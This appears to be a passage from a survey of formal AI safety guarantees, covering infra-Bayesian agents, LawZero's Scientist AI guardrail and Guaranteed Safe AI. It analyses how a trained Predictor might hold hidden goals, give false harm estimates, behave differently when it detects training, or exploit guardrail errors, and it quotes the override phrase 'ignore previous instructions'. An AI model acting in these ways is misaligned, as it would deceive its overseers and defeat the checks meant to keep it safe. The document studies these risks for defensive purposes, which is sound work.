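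Kosoy argues that averaging over the set would not help, because the average is a single distribution that makes definite predictions about the odd bits. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) complicates this argument by proving that one idealised predictor, without any credal sets, can learn partial rules that take the form of computable upper and lower limits on probabilities. That predictor relies on an oracle no ordinary computer has, and the result concerns prediction, so it doesn't show how to act on the part that stays unknown.

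An infra-Bayesian agent usually has many partial hypotheses and an ordinary prior over them. One might be that the even bits are all 0, another that they alternate. The agent scores a plan by

value of a plan = sum over hypotheses of (probability of the hypothesis × worst expected reward within it)

The agent averages where it has probabilities and assumes the worst only where it has none. If the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

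### A bet against a good predictor

Gelb describes a bet that an expected-utility agent accepts and a maximin agent refuses. The bet uses two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. A second agent, Omega, chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

A Bayesian agent that thinks its answers have no influence on the truth expects to gain 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1, or 5 cents, so it bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict what the agent will say. The agent is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that the agent will get wrong, so the agent's average result is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents.

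The maximin agent's credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question. For any pattern of bets, some distribution in the set gives an average loss. Refusing is worth zero under every distribution, so the agent refuses. If the agent had a coin that Omega could not predict, it could toss the coin to choose each answer and get its 5 cents back. Refusing is therefore right only if Omega might predict the coin too.

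Omega is the predictor in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which it fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a small version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent can take a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. The open box always contains $1, and the closed box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the closed box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and their infra-Bayesian agent switched to that choice at this threshold. The agent had full knowledge of the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the experiment tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

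### Updating without changing the plan

Maximin causes problems when an agent receives new evidence. Suppose a robot has two models and no probabilities for them. If a warning light comes on, the robot can continue or turn back.

| | Chance that the light comes on | Reward for going on | Reward for turning back | Reward if the light stays off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
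| Model B | 1% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the light comes on, the plan "go on if it does" is worth 0.75 in model A and 0.495 in model B, so its worst case is 0.495. The plan to turn back has a worst case of 0.35, so the robot plans to go on. When the light does come on, the obvious method is to update each model separately and compare the worst cases again. Going on now has a worst case of 0 and turning back has one of 0.2, so the robot abandons its plan, even though the plan already allowed for the light coming on.

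The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping two more numbers for each model: the probability the model gave to what happened (here 0.5 and 0.01) and the expected reward from the branch that did not happen (0.25 and 0.495). With these included, going on is again worth 0.75 and 0.495, and the robot sticks to its plan. Model B can no longer dominate the decision because it gave the light a very low probability. Full infra-Bayesian hypotheses are more general than credal sets because they include these extra numbers. If each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

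### The regret bounds

Theorists measure learning by regret, the reward an agent loses because it did not know the right hypothesis from the start. In the infra-Bayesian version, over T rounds,

regret = T × (best guaranteed reward per round under the true hypothesis) − expected total reward

In the bits example, the agent's earnings are compared with the $50 it could guarantee, rather than the $100 it could have made by knowing every bit. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses this lower standard because in some problems, regret against the usual standard, the best action in hindsight, grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

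A useful bound grows more slowly than T. If regret is 10√T, the average regret per round is 1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after a million. The published bounds have this √T form, apart from logarithmic factors. Kosoy proved the first of them in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), for bandits in which each arm has a credal set of outcomes and an adversary picks from the set on every round.

| Work | Problem | Bound on regret grows with | Efficient algorithm |
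|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear robust bandits, Z dimensions | Z²√T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear robust bandits, Z dimensions | Z√T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | H√(S³AT) | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear robust bandits in which the arms and outcomes each form a ball | √T | Yes |

An algorithm is efficient if its computing time grows only as a power of the problem's size. Kosoy wrote in *linear infra bayesian bandits* that no efficient algorithm was known, probably because nobody had got around to finding one. Kosoy and Pathak found one in October 2026, but they also proved that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for those is very unlikely.

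A simpler algorithm in the same paper, with regret of about T^(2/3), shows how such a learner works. Unknown linear rules limit which average outcomes each arm can have. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that represents the combinations of arm and outcome it treats as possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case within the ellipsoid, plays it many times and averages the outcomes to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can't be many of them.

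The ellipsoid starts small, which makes the learner optimistic. The learner finds out that an arm can produce a bad outcome by playing it and getting one. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead assumes that an untried action may be disastrous. Optimism is harmless in a bandit, where every round starts afresh and the loss per round is limited. But a √T bound on total regret does not guarantee that a robot will avoid a first fall down a staircase. Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement-learning result also assumes repeated episodes, so a mistake in one does not carry over to the next.

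### How much caution costs

A common objection to maximin is that something terrible might always happen, so the agent will do nothing. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. They reply that the agent's degree of pessimism, β, can be lower than 100%. A 99% pessimistic agent should still exploit any pattern that it is 99% sure of, and they think people often miss such patterns. They argue this informally and do not test it.

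Infra-Bayesianism instead weights the worst case under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose a robot assigns 95% probability to a normal world, where going is worth at least 0.8 and staying at least 0.2, and 5% to a world where anything can happen. In the second world, the worst case is 0 whatever the robot does. Going therefore scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and staying scores 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, so the robot goes. The second hypothesis lowers both scores but doesn't change the choice. If the robot had no probabilities for the two worlds, both actions would have a worst case of 0, and maximin would rank them equally.

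Aryal and colleagues measured the cost of caution with what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. One arm of a two-armed bandit pays 1 point 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, and the agent has to find out which is which. In "risky" worlds the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally costs 1,000 points. The maximin agent had no probability for whether its world was risky. These are the results for agents that always took the action with the highest current value:

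| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maximin | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Maximin | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Maximin protected the agent against a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds it had about 100 times the regret of the Bayesian agent, equal to the regret from 99 pulls of the worse arm. The Bayesian agent that failed had an extreme prior, and a moderately cautious one would have given much the same protection as maximin. Choosing the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 points per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 on average in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which would avoid that arm whenever it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4%.

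### Who chooses the set, and who is the mentor

Maximin decisions can depend on small details of the set. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent picks the second arm, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.4. If the designers had set the second range to 0.29 to 0.8, the agent would have picked the first arm. With the original ranges, it never switches to the first arm, however often that arm does better, because the hypothesis allows the probabilities to change on every round. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switches.

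Kosoy answers the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that a partial hypothesis is much easier to get right than a complete one. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but describing the people around it requires a set of distributions. Realizability then becomes a far weaker assumption, though at least one of the sets must still contain the truth. Widening a set makes it more likely to contain the truth but weakens the guarantee, and the set of all distributions, which is certain to contain the truth, provides no guarantee at all.

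Another problem with Cohen and Hutter's agent is that it depends on a mentor, who must be available at any step, which is hard to arrange for a car on a motorway, and must not cause the disasters that the agent is supposed to avoid. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never get into a complicated failure might still not recognise one in progress. They therefore have the mentor act, rather than relying on the mentor to spot and veto dangerous plans.

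Later work relaxes parts of this. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* can have several mentors and is meant never to do anything that all of them would avoid. It follows a randomly chosen mentor at random times, less often as time goes on, and also hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward falls below a threshold. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can achieve high reward even when some mistakes are permanent and the number of states is infinite. Its method needs a measure of how similar two states are, so the agent can tell when the mentor's earlier advice still applies.

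### Proofs and working programs

The theorems in both programmes have conventional written proofs that, unlike the ACAS X proofs, have not been checked by machine. Cohen and Hutter's agent exists as pseudocode. Aryal and colleagues' agent runs, and its code is public. However, it handles only problems with a few outcomes and no changing state, and its regret still grows in proportion to T. Their evidence that the program is correct comes from experiments, including one in which it exactly matched an ordinary Bayesian agent when both used the same single set of probabilities.

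The most promising link to verification is the robust MDP, in which each action has a set of possible distributions over the next state. Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement-learning bound applies to robust MDPs, and the backward calculation for interval models already finds the worst-case risk in simple ones if the sets are known. Learning the sets from experience is much harder. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can learn them with regret that grows as √T.

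## The safety argument for LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' 2024 guardrail needs an oracle that supplies posterior probabilities. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, plans to train a large neural network to estimate them as part of a system called Scientist AI. The network might acquire its own goals during training and report low probabilities of harm because doing so serves those goals, a danger that the 2024 theorems do not cover.

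In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues argue that the right training method would make this extremely unlikely. They blame the danger on how companies train language models today. A model first learns to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals, and then learns to give answers that people reward. Either stage can produce goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, which they call implicit agency.

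### Separating claims from facts

LawZero plans to use much the same texts as other developers but to rewrite them first, a step it calls contextualization. Most sentences become communication acts, such as "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards". That record is true even though the claim in it is false. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems get a separate form, called factual syntax. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours in spring 2026 that engineers would choose the form for a whole source at a time. For sentences that make no claim, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "Hello!", which the system would store as something a person said.

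*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a hypothetical internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. A model that imitates text would become more likely to repeat the claim. The researchers expect a model trained on contextualized records to learn more about the people who make the claim, without necessarily changing its estimate of the Earth's shape.

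The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior given all the records. To learn about claims that nobody has verified, it has to treat "x is true" as one possible explanation for any record that reads "someone claimed x".

Suppose a mushroom has a 50% chance of being safe to eat, and a blogger writes that it is safe. If bloggers like this one call safe mushrooms safe 80% of the time and poisonous ones safe 20% of the time, the post raises the probability to 80%. If the blogger sells the mushrooms and would call them safe regardless, the probability stays at 50%.

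A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might matter, such as "the blogger sells these mushrooms". The Predictor estimates the probability of each one, and the system averages over the possibilities. If there is a 30% chance that the blogger is a seller, the probability that the mushroom is safe is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80%, or 71%. Even if the Explainer proposes misleading statements, it doesn't decide the answer, because the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. People can also read the statements used to reach the answer.

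From the verified facts, the network mainly learns a factual syntax that people can use to ask what is true rather than what someone would say. Most of these facts come from mathematics, programming and science, whereas many important questions are about people. Bengio and colleagues assume that the syntax will keep its meaning for those questions, and say that developers need to test this in any real system. They also specify what contextualization must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

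### The guardrail around the Predictor

The Predictor only answers questions. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, decides what to do with the answers. Before releasing one, it asks the Predictor how probable a specified harm would be if the system released the answer, and how probable if it withheld it. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, the scaffold withholds it. (The odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are their logarithm.)

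This limit differs from the 5% limit on the hospital robot because it uses log-odds. Raising a risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, as does raising it from one in a million to two in a million. A log-odds threshold is therefore strict about rare disasters, but it may also block an answer whose absolute effect on the risk is tiny.

Permitted increases can also add up, as they did for shielded agents. If 300 answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds, and the effects are additive, the log-odds rise by 3, which multiplies the odds by 20 and raises a risk of 0.1% to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use. They do not prove that the check on each answer keeps the total below this limit, even when the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. Designers would have to establish that for each deployment.

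### Training that ignores consequences

Earlier researchers had also proposed oracles that only answer questions. Bengio sees a flaw in training an oracle by rewarding accurate forecasts after deployment, because this could favour a system that makes the world easier to predict or misleads people into giving it more computing power.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. The training process may not reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences, and training can penalise a forecast for differing from the posterior. If LawZero later observes what happened after an answer, it can add that observation to the data for a new training run as an ordinary record.

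Developers usually save several versions of a network during training and keep the best one. LawZero's rule also applies to this choice, so they may compare versions only on the fixed data. If they instead compared accuracy after deployment, they might pick a version whose forecasts came true because people acted on them.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using symmetry. They consider rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way.

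They illustrate the idea with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. Publishing a forecast affects the next move, and any probability of "up" between 25% and 75% becomes correct once it is published. A Predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. But the setup stays the same if up and down are swapped, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that forecasts 75% at −3 must forecast 25% at 3. This rules out steering to 5, which requires forecasting 75% at both.

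The same symmetry does not rule out steering to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has and whether the Predictor's language can express them, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant. Because a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors, they require consequence invariance of the training process rather than of every partly trained Predictor. They acknowledge that this is hard to test from outside, and that the exact relation between the symmetry and the plain-language rule needs more work.

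### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even with an honest target, training might stop at a dangerous Predictor or pass through one on the way. To define "dangerous", the designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event, compared with a system that never answers, by more than the overall limit. The probabilities in this comparison come from the posterior.

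Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Two numbers then determine the bound:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks are random, before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within any band.

At every step of training,

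probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The table shows how this works with three bands and invented numbers.

| Loss | Dangerous share before training | Increase from training | Dangerous share after training | Trained Predictors in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 per million | × 2 | 2 per million | 5% |
| Medium | 4 per million | × 10 | 40 per million | 15% |
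| Low | 2 per million | × 50 | 100 per million | 80% |

Here R_shell is 4 per million and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 200 per million, or 0.02%. The actual probability, which is the average of the fourth column weighted by the last, is about 86 per million. The bound is higher because it combines the worst share and the worst increase, even though they come from different bands.

The proof first bounds the share in each band. Before training it is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. An average over the bands can't exceed the largest value in any of them, so the overall share after training is at most C_bad times R_shell. The proof assumes that a suitable C_bad exists and that training cannot produce kinds of Predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start.

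With a limited number of bands, some value of C_bad always exists, because no share can exceed 100%. If training increased the low-loss share by a factor of 100,000, the bound would be 40%. At a factor of 500,000, every low-loss Predictor would be dangerous and the bound would be a useless 200%. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once its condition is granted, and say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. The safety case depends on their informal arguments that both factors are small.

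### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R_shell applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. Bengio (2025) illustrated this with the board game Go in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If one move in 100 is good enough and a win takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose seriously harming 100 users would require the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

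Bengio and colleagues present this estimate as an illustration and say that their theorem does not assume independence. The estimate fails because errors can share a cause, just as multiplying two detectors' error rates fails when both miss the same files. A Predictor that does not recognise gradual manipulation could make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw. If one in 1,000 Predictors in some band had the flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.1%.

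An appendix replaces the independence assumption with the assumption that the Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with one dimension per question. If the Predictor answers 10,000 questions, any 100 chosen in advance account for 1% of the total squared error on average. The chance that they account for 2% or more is at most about three in a billion. If large enough errors on any one of a million different sets of 100 questions could cause the harm, the bound rises to about 0.3%.

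These numbers are again invented, and the errors of real networks do not point in random directions. A network that misjudges one question about poisons will probably misjudge similar ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which many Predictors with similar loss differ.

The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training gives no direct signal for finding the dangerous Predictors. By contrast, Go programs that learn by playing win reliably despite the odds of 10⁻²⁰⁰, because training rewards them for winning. Even without such a reward, training could raise the share of dangerous Predictors if danger happened to correlate with something training responds to, such as the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether such features predict which Predictors are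 dangerous.

Selection by customers or managers has a limited effect. A company that trains ten Predictors independently and keeps the one that performs best in use breaks the rule, but this can make the dangerous share at most ten times larger. Reinforcement learning is more worrying because it applies a small selection pressure at each of a very large number of steps.

Bengio described the guarantee to 80,000 Hours as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. That sounds stronger than the theorem, which compares trained Predictors with random ones that have the same loss. A random network with a low loss would predict the world well, and such networks are too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

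Researchers could disprove a claimed value of R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band, but failing to find them would not establish that value. The paper also gives a weaker result that does not depend on the argument about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system becomes safe in the limit if the posterior's own guardrail is adequate, but this provides no protection during training.

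### Harms outside the argument

The theorem covers danger from the Predictor's own hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

The argument excludes honest mistakes, which is a large omission. An AI agent could delete a hospital's records with one command, so a single wrong estimate by the guardrail would be enough to let this happen. If 1% of Predictors in a band made that mistake, R_shell would be at least 1%, and the coordination argument would not help. The argument is better suited to slow subversion over many answers than to sudden accidents.

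The posterior can also give a real hazard a low probability. Suppose a new industrial process releases a poison nobody has recorded. The posterior probability of harm is low, so an accurate Predictor also gives harm a low probability, and the guardrail does not block the process. The theorem does not count this Predictor as dangerous, because its definition of danger uses the posterior's probabilities. Like the 2024 bound, the accuracy argument also assumes that the possible models include a correct one.

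The paper sets aside the possibility that people misuse an honest Predictor, or tamper with its prior or data so that the posterior itself leads to harm. It also leaves out adversarial queries, which people design to make a system fail. Contextualization should give some protection against these, because it turns a hidden instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" into a record that someone wrote those words. But attackers look for atypical queries, and the accuracy results show only that confident errors become rare among typical ones.

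Agents built around the Predictor need their own safety case, and so do groups of interacting Predictors. Each Predictor might be safe alone, but their combined answers could affect a market or an election in a way that no single guardrail check covers.

### Hidden optimisers and latent knowledge

A common worry in AI safety is that training may produce an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues a goal different from the training objective. It could answer almost every question well and give false answers only when the answer mattered. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an optimiser would either show up in the Explainer's statements or require a sustained pattern of wrong probabilities, which the training objective penalises.

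The strength of that penalty depends on how much of the training concerns safety. Bengio and colleagues require safety questions to have a non-negligible weight. Suppose the weight is 1%, and causing the harm requires false answers to one in 1,000 of those questions. The errors then affect only one part in 100,000 of the training objective. A penalty that small might not remove them, so the argument still depends on such patterns being rare.

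The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder to coordinate. It might still answer differently if it could distinguish training from use. LawZero has studied how language models recognise two kinds of artificial noise inside their networks. Developers have used one of these kinds during training, so LawZero's researchers discuss whether it could signal that training is under way. If a Predictor changed its answers in response to such a signal, its training loss would no longer measure the errors it makes in use.

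Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has computed internally. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in 2021. A model trained on human statements may answer as a person would, even when its internal calculations contain better information. Developers cannot fix this by training the model on correct answers, because they do not have those answers for the most important questions.

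LawZero's approach expresses the unobserved variables in ordinary language, so that people can ask about them in factual syntax. Bengio calls this a partial solution. With enough data and computing power, a confident answer of "true" or "false" should be reliable, but the system may answer "unknown" about something it could have deduced. For a guardrail, this error is better than a confident wrong answer, because the guardrail can respond to "unknown" by blocking the action.

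Future harm is rarely certain either way, so Bengio asks whether its probability falls within a given range, which has a definite answer. For example, the data and the prior mathematically determine whether the posterior probability that a patient will be injured tomorrow lies between 1% and 2%, even if finding out takes enormous computing power. The Predictor can therefore report a range for the risk.

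This does not cover knowledge that the network cannot express in words. Asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio also said that the meaning of the unobserved statements might drift. "The patient is unharmed" might come to mean "the hospital has recorded no injury", much like the theory that equates harm with the record of harm. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the true meaning because it explains more of the data, and they propose checks with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Those checks would detect a meaning that changes with the wording but could miss one that is consistently wrong.

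### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the event it is about. Suppose a widely trusted system estimates the chance that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the risk is 5%. If it publishes 80%, they withdraw their money and the risk is 80%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish, and a system with a hidden goal could choose the one that serves that goal.

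LawZero's solution is to ask the Predictor what would happen if the system published a particular number. That question has one answer for each number. The scaffold then looks for numbers that would remain correct after publication and chooses among them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If a traffic forecast changes drivers' routes so much that no number stays correct, the scaffold can choose the number with the smallest error.

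The choice still affects the world, but people can inspect the rule that determines it. The "what if" answers are the weak point, because the data include only the result of the published forecast, not the results of the alternatives. Fornasiere and colleagues describe accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals as an open problem.

### What LawZero has built by late 2026

Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice. They also fear that it will arrive too late, because leading models are advancing quickly and matching them is expensive. Bengio replied that Scientist AI can use the same network designs, hardware and raw data as other models, and differs only in its training objective and how the data is prepared. Running it as a full-size guardrail would roughly double the computing required, although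 a specialised guardrail could be smaller.

The faster routes give up the mathematical guarantee. LawZero could fine-tune an existing language model, which means continuing to train it, on contextualized data with the new objective. But Bengio said the theory requires training from scratch, because an existing model may already have hidden goals. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. In spring 2026, Bengio said LawZero had about 35 million US dollars in philanthropic funding and that he hoped for hundreds of millions from governments.

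LawZero planned to train models with fewer than ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also planned to fine-tune larger models and measure whether deception falls as training continues. In early tests, most of the openly available models that LawZero tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, so a drop in scores does not show that the new objective makes a model less capable. Bengio suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks.

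LawZero (2026) says that by the end of July 2026 it had published the theory, and Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's main components. On 10 November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. The Logic's *the small team in montreal trying to save the world from ai* reports that LawZero also hopes to build its methods into the models of companies such as Cohere.

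A guardrail based on a fine-tuned model could still be useful. Bengio argues that it would help because companies now have to choose between small monitors that a clever agent can outwit and large ones that may share the agent's faults. A monitor with a different training history might catch errors that both kinds miss. The evidence for such a guardrail would have to come from tests, because the theorem would not apply to it.

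### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Most companies want AI that acts, so Bengio also plans an agentic version. Its scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then take a good one. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that such scaffolding can give a goalless predictor goals, so the original guarantee depends on people choosing not to add it. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum critique, predicts that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

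An agent that searches for good actions may also exploit the guardrail's errors, a problem the 2024 paper left open. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An agent that examines 5,000 harmful plans will find about five that pass, and if those are also the most effective plans for reaching the user's goal, it will choose one of them.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the answer is to train the Predictor and the agent together in the same network. The Predictor would estimate how reliable its own harm estimates are, and training would stop the agent from optimising its choices where those estimates are unreliable. He believes the same kind of mathematics then gives the agent an exponentially small chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal. This requires the network to detect where its harm estimates are unreliable, although he said the formal guarantee does not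 depend on the uncertainty estimates.

The agent would also have to learn without rewards for what its actions achieve. Bengio proposes training it on recorded histories of what various agents did and what followed, then adding the agent's own experience in later training runs. The July paper warns that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the selection pressure the design is meant to remove. Its theorem does not cover agents. LawZero describes agents as a current research direction, and Bengio expects the agentic version to take "more years than months".

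## Guaranteed Safe AI and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Bengio's guardrail is one of several proposals for AI systems that come with a proof or a calculated limit on risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a shared name and definition. Its 17 authors include Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Sanjit Seshia. In the same year, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, launched a £59 million programme to build such a system. ARIA has since dropped much of the original plan.

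Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees because tests can find dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. Developers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

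### A definition with graded levels

An AI system counts as guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should state how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier may supply a proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing power grows. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and its simplifications should overstate the danger where possible.

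The AI can be a black box, since the verifier checks what the AI proposes to do. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the other parts by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Part | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
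| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: a pool of people judges the system | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

For the hospital robot, the low levels would consist of a learned simulation of the corridor, a panel of nurses who watch the robot drive, and some trial runs. At the middle levels, engineers and hospital staff would check every cause and effect in the corridor model, write a rule against collisions, and run randomised tests. Nobody has a plausible way to reach the top level for specifications, and the proposal doesn't depend on reaching it.

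The definition is looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it includes guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computing. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where the engineers know how much they have left unchecked after a finite time. A hospital that bought a robot with the weaker kind of guarantee would have no figure for the risk of using it on a given day.

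A high level on one scale can also hide a weakness on another. An approach reaches the top level for world models by using no world model and proving a property that holds in every possible world. The properties that Katz and colleagues proved about the ACAS Xu networks fit this description but did not rule out collisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Engineers could start on code translation today. The specification is that the old and new programs behave the same, and the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Stabilising the climate requires a world model of how the whole climate system responds to geoengineering.

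### Probabilities and sets of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using probabilities only for uncertainties where those probabilities can be trusted, and a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached for the rest, including human behaviour. The verifier then has to confirm that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and readable, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

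Suppose the maker has measured that the robot's brakes fail once in 1,000 stops. A person ahead may walk on, stand still or step into the robot's path, and a collision happens only if the person steps out and the brakes fail. If the designers assume that one person in 100 steps out, the risk per encounter is one in 100,000. If they have no good grounds for that assumption, they can leave the probability of each action unspecified. The verifier then calculates the collision risk for each action and reports the highest, one in 1,000, which holds whether the person steps out by accident or on purpose.

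Verifying against the worst case makes the robot more cautious. If the set also includes people who jump out of a doorway half a metre ahead, too close for any brakes to stop the robot in time, a collision is certain in the worst case and the verifier can never approve any movement. Somebody has to decide which behaviours to leave out, just as the ACAS X researchers had to decide how hard a pilot might accelerate the wrong way.

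### How model errors accumulate

A proof about a model is worth less if the model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much less. Suppose engineers have proved that a policy stays safe in the model for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

probability that the policy stays safe in reality ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

| Steps | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
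|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0% | 36.8% |

A robot that makes one decision per second makes 1,000 decisions in 17 minutes and a million in less than 12 days. A model that is right 99.9% of the time is wrong about once in every 1,000 decisions, so on its own it cannot support a guarantee for even one trip round the hospital.

The formula can overstate the risk of an accident, because a wrong prediction may not cause one. It can also understate the risk, because it requires the error rate to stay below ε at each step given that the model has been right so far, not just on average over many runs. For example, if every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error at a random step, the model is still wrong at any given step with probability 0.001, but the chance of a run without errors is zero instead of 37%.

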